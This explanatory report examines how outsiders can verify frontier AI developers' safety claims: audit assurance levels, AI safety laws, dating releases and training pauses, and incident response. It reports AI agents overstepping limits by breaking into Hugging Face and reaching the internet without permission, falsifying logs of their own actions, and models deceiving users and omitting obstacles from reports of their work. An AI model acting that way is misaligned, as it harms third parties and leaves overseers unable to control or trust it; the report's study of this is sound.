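*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to define what an AI safety audit should be. It defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep and secure access to non-public information.

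Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation. An auditor can verify Company A's claim of 200 hours of red-teaming by checking the log. Evaluating the red-teaming means judging whether 200 hours was enough and whether the team was competent. The claim can be true even if the red-teaming was inadequate.

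Brundage and colleagues think that auditors should look at the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or a setting after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product.
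- Each component passes on its own, but the assembled system is unsafe.
- The public service is well protected, but the model weights behind it are easy to steal.

To show how much an audit can rule out, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on or off, its chain of thought, and a few internal documents and interviews | Finds glaring problems, but relies heavily on the company's own statements |
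| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, computing records, unredacted safety arguments, and interviews across departments | Finds negligence and cherry-picked results, but could miss problems outside the sample or a sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, processes and relevant internal communications, with continuous monitoring | Finds most concealment, but assumes that the monitoring itself works |
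| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, and several independent audit teams | Meant to catch deliberate deception by a well-resourced company |

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest that AAL-4 might one day support agreements between states, but neither it nor AAL-3 is feasible yet.

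Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of December 2025 at AAL-1, well above most outside evaluations, and count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at that level. They acknowledge that even AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, later in 2026, doesn't fit any level neatly. Its length and its use of internal data and interviews resemble AAL-2, but METR couldn't run the unreleased models, and even AAL-1 includes running the system under audit. The level is a useful summary, but readers also need a list of what the auditors saw to learn about limits like this one.

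### Objections to the proposal

Ajeya Cotra objects that the field lacks agreed methods for measuring the most serious risks. Her objection applies directly to the evaluation half of the definition, and Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against. Her objection has less force against verification, because checking whether a team worked 200 hours or whether a committee met before a release doesn't require a settled science of AI risk.

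The descriptions of what each assurance level can detect are expectations drawn from early AI assessments and other industries. Nobody yet knows from experience how often an AAL-2 audit would catch a cherry-picked result. A trial could measure this, for example by planting known errors in a company's records and counting how many the auditors find. Until then, "moderate assurance" is best read as a description of how hard the auditors looked.

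Who pays auditors can also affect their independence. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They propose disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and an official body to oversee the auditors. AAL-3 would require someone other than the company to fund the audit. Another risk is that careful developers pay for audits while careless ones skip them.

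Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors under public supervision, although a government inspector can compel a company to open its files. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and that private auditors would spread power more widely. But they also blame excessive self-certification and deference for the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, and a private auditor whom the developer can replace may well become deferential. The proposal therefore depends a good deal on the supervisory body, which doesn't exist yet.

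The paper has authors from more than two dozen organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies. They know this work well, but some would benefit from greater demand for it.

### Laws that rely on the developer's own documents

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act mostly rely on documents that developers write themselves, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out.

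California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office reports of critical incidents and periodic summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, but the public sees neither. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years, which lets investigators later compare what the company published with what it knew.

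No named executive has to sign these documents, but the company is liable for them. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, and the vague promises they found won't help settle the question.

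New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law, requiring public frameworks and transparency reports, as well as confidential incident reports to a new state office. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks, and a report on each model before they put it on the European market. The public gets at most a summary. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. The AI Office sees much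 more than a reader in California does, but outsiders have to trust it to read what it receives.

### Laws that bring in auditors

Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028.

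The act also copies much of the California and New York model. Developers must publish a framework and transparency reports, and regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from internal use. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), they must report critical incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger. No Illinois audit exists yet, and the audit requirement will not have taken effect in 2026, so a developer that cites the act that year has not shown that it was independently audited.

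Two California bills deal with the auditors themselves. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and take complaints about them. Auditors would give their reports to the companies they audited, so the public could identify the auditors but not see their findings. Both bills have been through several versions, so the current texts may differ from these descriptions.

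### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
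- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord was still voluntary in December 2026. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026), it creates no enforceable federal requirements. Companies that sign it report to their own boards and don't have to file anything with the government. Of the parts of an attestation, the accord supplies a claim (that the controls work as intended) and a kind of signatory, but not the criteria, period or level of confidence.

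Arnold & Porter warns that regulators or private parties might still sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices if it ignores the accord, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission might act if a public company's departure from its commitment amounted to a material misrepresentation. Such a case would need evidence of what the company did, and under the accord, the company holds nearly all of that evidence.

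### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create two separate outside checks on AI developers. One is an annual audit of whether a developer followed its own published framework. The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need the audit. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other.

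The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation". Its main job would be to judge whether the company's safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its risk. Despite the organisation's name, this is closer to what Brundage and colleagues call evaluation. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time.

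The bill gives these organisations an unusual reason to be candid. One of them could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. An evaluator friendly to the developer would therefore risk its licence each time it left a problem out of a report.

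Developers would publish a redacted version of the annual audit report and send it to the Commerce Department and the US attorney general, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill would prohibit verification organisations from making material misrepresentations in their reports. It would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, including those in Illinois. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never take place.

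HB 9925 had not become law by December 2026. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so someone will have to reintroduce it unless it passes by early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form AI legislation would take.

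OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill, which would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

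### Who sees what

In the table, "company only" includes material that an auditor sees in confidence.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Public | Regulator only | Company only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Framework, transparency reports | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Unredacted documents, test records |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Framework, transparency reports | Incident reports | Unredacted documents, test records |
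| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Framework, transparency reports | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Records behind the audit |
| California AB 1405 (2025 draft) | Proposal | Details of enrolled auditors | Complaints about auditors | Audit reports |
| EU code of practice | In force for signatories | Summaries at most | Frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Records the AI Office hasn't requested |
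| White House accord | Voluntary | The accord itself | Nothing | Internal and external audit reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Framework, transparency reports, redacted audit report | Incident reports, verification organisations' assessments | Unredacted records behind the audit |

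## Checking staged releases and training pauses

Customers, resellers and cloud companies all keep dated records, so an outsider doesn't need an auditor or a court to find out when a company started selling a model. Training pauses are much harder to check because they happen inside the company.

### Records that date a release

Developers rarely publish a full list of when they widened access to a model, so an outsider has to assemble one from several kinds of record.

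| Record | What it can date | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model list and changelog of the programming interface | When customers' code could use the model | Different accounts may see different lists |
| Price page | When the developer was ready to charge | The price may appear before access does |
| Cloud catalogue | When another company began selling the model | Dates can differ by region |
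| Tester programme | Who had early access | Members may have agreed not to talk |
| App version | When the model could have reached an app's users | Developers can switch features on later |
| Users' first reports | When someone outside got an answer | Users often copy dates from announcements |
| Archived copy of any of these | The latest date by which the page existed | The page may be much older than the copy |

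Most of these records establish only the earliest or the latest time an event could have happened. If an ordinary account requests the model and gets an error, then requests it later and gets an answer, access opened for that account between the two requests. A short program that queries the interface for its model list every hour narrows the interval to an hour. Few people save their errors, so someone reconstructing a release afterwards usually knows only that access had opened by a certain time.

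Companies also overwrite their price pages, so other people's records of old prices are useful. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on his programming blog, recorded the launch price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. APIYI (2026), a reseller of access to AI models, recorded the same prices. Readers can use these records to confirm the claim in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40, was 20% cheaper in November.

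Two records independently support a release date only if neither is the source of the other's date. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced on 8 September in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that customers of Bedrock, its service for AI models, could use Astra. AWS's catalogue entry, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same launch date, but both come from Amazon and so count as one source. Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, tried the model and described the results on 9 September in *I Tried Out OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, Now Generally Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Classmethod took the 8 September date from Amazon, so its article is independent evidence only that the model worked by the 9th.

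### The access timeline for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. A group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said a broadly available version was coming soon but would not give a date.

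The rollout began two days later with a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access "in the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and through its API, Microsoft Azure and Bedrock.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence | Could outsiders confirm it? |
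|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out Critical | OpenAI's post | The announcement, but not the test results |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run | OpenAI's post of 1 September | No |
| 1 September | OpenAI names Astra Critical | OpenAI's post | The announcement, and possibly part of the finding |
| 3 September | Limited rollout | OpenAI's launch post, Axios | Members of the programme could |
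| By 5 September | A reseller offers Astra through the programming interface | APIYI's log | Yes, with an account there |
| 8 September | Astra opens on Bedrock | AWS's notice, Classmethod's test the next day | Yes |
| Soon after 3 September | Paying ChatGPT users get Astra | OpenAI's promise | Yes, with subscribers' dated screenshots |

The reseller's entry is timestamped 09:51 on 5 September in a time zone eight hours ahead of UTC. In San Francisco it was still 18:51 on 4 September, so wider access began about one day after the limited rollout, not two. Converting every entry to one time zone prevents this kind of mistake.

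Some records conflict about when a model became available. In a copy of its announcement from 3 September, Microsoft describes Astra as already available in Foundry, its Azure service for AI models, but OpenAI had told Azure customers to expect it in the coming days. Microsoft may have published the page early, opened the service early, or meant that only the first group of organisations had access. A log from an ordinary Foundry customer on 3 or 4 September would show whether the service was open to such customers by then.

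The dates show that OpenAI widened access in stages, but not that it learned anything from the first stage. A day or so is very little time for a developer to hear about problems from a small group before releasing to a larger one. OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model, by contrast, took most of 2019. The company published only a small version in February because it feared misuse of the full model, then released larger versions until the full one came out in November. Anyone could download each version and confirm the stages.

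Advanced cyber access is the part of Astra's release where staging could matter most, but it is also the hardest for the public to follow, because only programme members know when they received access. OpenAI doesn't stage every release of a Critical model this way. GPT-6.2 Astra meets the same cyber threshold, but subscribers to several paid ChatGPT plans had it from launch, according to Infobae.

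Customers can check whether the public version declines advanced cyber work. A security researcher could send the same legitimate request from an ordinary account and an approved one, then publish both answers. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes stop harmless work. Customers can see directly that the checks exist, because users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may have to review a flagged action, and a flagged task sent through the programming interface stops.

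It is harder to learn how well the checks work. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk, so two honest customers may report different refusals. The company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who tried to measure that rate independently would look like an attacker and might lose the account.

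Outsiders might be able to confirm part of the Critical finding. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers. The maintainers could later say whether the flaws were real, but not whether the model had worked without human help, which is part of OpenAI's definition of Critical.

OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. To confirm a delay, an outsider needs an earlier planned date, and on 1 September the company was still declining to give one. The limited rollout came 27 days after the first warning, but OpenAI might have needed many of those days anyway. The new interruptions in the product are evidence that some safety work took place. OpenAI says another purpose of the delay was to isolate its research computers, but customers can't see any sign of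 that work.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in which OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, describes several stoppages. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then cleared them to resume one by one. The two-week pause applied only to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run and a significant part of the work on Astra were still on hold on 18 August.

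Smaller training runs and tests continued during OpenAI's two-week pause, so "OpenAI paused training" would be too broad. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) correctly refers to "some aspects" of training. OpenAI gave no start or end date, which makes the claim hard to compare with other records. The claim would be much easier to check if OpenAI named the paused runs and said when each stopped and restarted.

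The September pause is better documented, but its dates are still unclear. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* traces it to 20 September, when a research model in training reached the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, dates the decision to halt to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed incidents involving government websites. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

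An eleven-day pause fits a start on 20 September. If the pause began on the 25th, it lasted only six days. OpenAI may have stopped the affected run on the 20th, extended the pause to other work later, and counted the eleven days from the first stop.

OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For 22 days, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought training was still paused. OpenAI had said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, but it set no measurable condition, so an outsider could not show that it restarted too early.

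The September pause did leave one useful outside trace. While testing its defences, OpenAI found and reported a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers then released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This supports OpenAI's claim that it spent the pause on security testing, but doesn't show how much testing OpenAI did or whether its defences are now adequate.

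Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Outside evaluators would know if their own tests had stopped and could date the halt from their emails and calendars, but they might not be free to say so. Tests can also stop because a contract ends. Probably no one outside the company saw the training pause, unless an evaluator had access to internal systems.

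| Pause | When the public heard | Who outside the company could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | 18 August | An evaluator with access to the training logs |
| OpenAI's September pause | 25 September for the start, 23 October for the end | An evaluator with access to the logs, or outside testers whose work on those models stopped |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | 31 August | The evaluators who ran them |
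| Anthropic's higher-risk training | 31 August | An evaluator with access to the logs |

Customers who notice changes around a pause may read too much into them. *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, from the news aggregator SentiSense, relays researchers' reports that OpenAI had withdrawn their access to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. If the researchers published dated notices, these could confirm that OpenAI had restricted the programme, but not whether any training had stopped, because a company can restrict customers and keep training.

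### Computing power as evidence of a pause

Although training uses a great deal of electricity, a pause may not show up in a data centre's power use, because the machines are expensive and a developer that stops one job has good reason to give them another. OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and tests in August. In September it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, which also takes computing power. Its expanded monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers.

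Suppose a data centre uses 30 units of power for reinforcement learning, 50 for serving customers and 20 for everything else. The company pauses the reinforcement learning and gives most of those machines other work that uses 25 units. Total use falls from 100 to 95, but lower customer demand over a weekend could cause the same drop.

As an invented example, suppose that power use stays steady in 80% of training pauses and 95% of ordinary fortnights, and drops sharply in the rest. A drop would then be fair evidence of a pause, but steady use would be almost no evidence against one. An outsider who starts at even odds should raise their belief in a pause to 80% after seeing a drop, and lower it only to about 46% after seeing steady use.

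More detailed readings might help, since one very large training run can make thousands of chips work in step. Reinforcement learning is harder to pick out because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Putting a run on hold before it starts causes no drop in the readings.

Records of which job ran on which machines would be much better evidence, but the developer or its cloud provider holds them.

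### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI said that it had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but had shelved it. The company sold GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and then, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders can easily confirm that it skipped a 6.1 version of Astra. But they can't tell from the version numbers why it did so, or whether it really planned to launch the model in October.

OpenAI said that the model had failed its safety standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work. According to Mint, she also described a trade-off between making a model more persistent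 and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions.

Companies also drop products that cost too much or perform poorly, and "safety" is a more flattering reason than either. But a company looking for a flattering excuse would probably not admit that its model had deceived users. The stated reason is therefore fairly believable, though the public has no test results for GPT-6.1 Astra to check it against.

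OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released the new models even though the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists a similar weakness: they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra.

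The explanation for shelving 6.1 could still be true. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than 6.1 on this point and only slightly worse than GPT-6. To check this, an outsider would need results from the same tests for all three models and the pass mark OpenAI used in September and in November.

### Comparing dated versions of a policy

A company can also make a pause less likely by changing the rule that would require it. To find such a change, an outsider can compare saved copies of the safety policy, as with system cards, and restate each promise about pausing as a condition and an action.

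Anthropic changed its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The two promises are roughly these:

- Before: if Anthropic can't put adequate safeguards in place, it pauses development.
- After: if Anthropic can't put adequate safeguards in place and has a significant lead over its competitors, it pauses development.

The extra condition weakens the promise, because Anthropic could now continue in some situations where it would previously have had to stop. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the two texts. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell when the new condition applies, because they would have to know how far ahead Anthropic is and how large a lead counts as significant.

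Anthropic's reason was that a careful developer that stops alone may achieve little if less careful rivals keep building the same capabilities. Outsiders can't confirm that this was its only motive, but they can judge the argument, which has some force. But the promise now lapses when competition is close, which is when a company is under most pressure to skip safeguards. Still, outsiders are better off with a weak promise that Anthropic will keep than a strong one it would abandon under pressure.

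The date also determines which text applies to later events. Whether Anthropic's policy required its halts in the summer of 2026 depends on version 3.0, not on the older promise that many news stories had described.

The same comparison can show that a rule stayed the same. A company that wanted to avoid calling Astra Critical could have raised the threshold between its first warning and its final decision. But the definition of Critical in OpenAI's post of 1 September is essentially the same as the one in its post of 7 August, so OpenAI didn't change the published standard in those 25 days. On 18 August it also said it would revise the framework to cover training more fully, so anyone who wants to check the next decision about a Critical model should save a copy of the current framework before it is replaced.

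## Checking incident response

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face left much better evidence than the training pauses that followed it, because Hugging Face kept records too. The attack is therefore a good case for checking the sample declaration's last claim, that the company has a process for incidents.

Any company with a written procedure can truthfully claim to have an incident response process. An outsider can learn more by checking six steps separately: detection (noticing the problem), containment (stopping it), notification (telling the people affected), investigation (working out what happened), repair (fixing the cause) and disclosure (telling the public). A company may do one step well and another badly, for instance by noticing a break-in within minutes but telling nobody for months.

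| Step | Trace it could leave | Who holds the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first alert, and notes by the staff who read it | Developer, or the victim if it noticed first |
| Containment | Shutdown times, cancelled passwords, the last hostile entry in a log | Developer and victim |
| Notification | Dated emails and calls | Sender and recipient |
| Investigation | A report that states its period, data and authors | Investigators, and the public if they publish |
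| Repair | Change records, tests of the fix, a corrected version of faulty software | Developer and software suppliers |
| Disclosure | A dated announcement and saved copies of it | Anyone |

An outsider also needs to know whether a developer measures its reporting time from the incident or from its discovery. A developer that takes 80 days to notice a break-in and one day to report it can say that it reported within a day, though the victim will count 81 days.

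### Contained and escaped incidents

Suppose a model breaks out of a test at Company A but reaches only Company A's own computers. An engineer notices, stops the test and closes the ticket. All the traces are inside the company, so nobody else can find out unless the company tells them.

If the model gets into another company's systems, that company has its own logs. It may also hire forensic specialists, call the police and warn its customers. Company A can't edit any of those records or control when the other company discloses the incident.

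If escaped incidents are more likely to become public than contained ones, then finding nothing published is stronger evidence against an escaped incident. As an invented example, suppose that developers disclose 20% of the incidents they contain, and that 90% of the incidents that reach someone else become public. An outsider who starts at even odds that Company A had a contained incident last year, and then finds nothing published, should lower that probability to about 44%. For an escaped incident, the same outsider should lower it to about 9%.

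The victim's records also have gaps. A small organisation may not notice the intrusion, or may notice it but be unable to tell who was behind it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind the attack or which model was involved. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, had brought in outside forensic specialists and had told law enforcement. OpenAI can't have shaped this account, because neither company had yet connected OpenAI with the attack.

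The rest of the dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI only |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a cyber test. They advise that it need not stop | OpenAI only |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. OpenAI takes the affected system offline | OpenAI only |
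| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | OpenAI only |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Both companies, and METR from transcripts |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Anyone |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected | Both companies |
| 19 July | New alerts about agents on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI only |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
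| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Anyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports | Anyone |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack, and 23 days from the June alert, to recognise the attack as its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board in early July. No outsider has confirmed the early dates, but they are fairly believable because they make the company look worse.

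Accounts differ on who discovered OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July announcement that its own security team had found the unusual activity. California's attorney general later alleged that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. The technical report is partly consistent with both accounts. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and investigators at first had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face's disclosure. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Each company holds a copy of that exchange, so a court could settle the order of events without relying on either company's memory.

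The accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped being independent on 20 July, when the companies began working together. OpenAI's announcement included a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. Agreement between their later accounts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the records each made alone.

Containment took longer than the announcement suggests. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using that family of internal models was shut down, but they later found another checkpoint from the family and shut it down on 29 July. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this sequence. The only outside company that can confirm any of OpenAI's repairs is JFrog, which makes the software that the agents abused inside OpenAI. JFrog received OpenAI's reports of the flaws and worked with it to test the fixes, so it can confirm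 the repairs to its own software but not OpenAI's other new controls.

### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

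Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. As usual, METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

They state the limits of the work at length:

- OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, which is probably why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.
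- OpenAI's own investigation, its safeguards and its planned repairs were out of scope. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check the claims in it.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The team says that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.
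- They could not put questions to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.
- The transcripts were so long that AI agents did most of the reading, and these agents made errors that the team sometimes missed for a while. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them.

The outsiders therefore examined only part of one of the six steps, the investigation. Their report raises the account of what the agents did from documented to attested, but OpenAI's account of its alerts, shutdowns and repairs is still only documented. A reader who hears that METR "independently investigated the incident" could easily assume that outsiders had checked those too.

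Within its scope, the work improved because the investigators questioned whether they had all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they noted that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied another 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had touched the message board. The team then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 is about large enough to support that conclusion. If they traced all 100, the missing share is very probably below 3%, because with 3% missing the chance of tracing all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

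Agents had also falsified records of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. These were small experiments and easy to spot, and the team found no sign of anything larger. But OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it, so the team couldn't rule out edits made in between. A developer's internal log is weaker evidence when the agents under investigation could write to it. Hugging Face's log is a useful second source, although the agents had been inside its systems as well.

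Wijk and colleagues write that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. One reader, commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the LessWrong forum, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed fuller inquiries that would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the causes. METR thinks such an inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first look can give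 the public basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI seem to be an example of the narrower kind.

### California's lawsuit

Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter makes it riskier for a developer to delete records that only it holds. Official statements also need checking. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but it had not.

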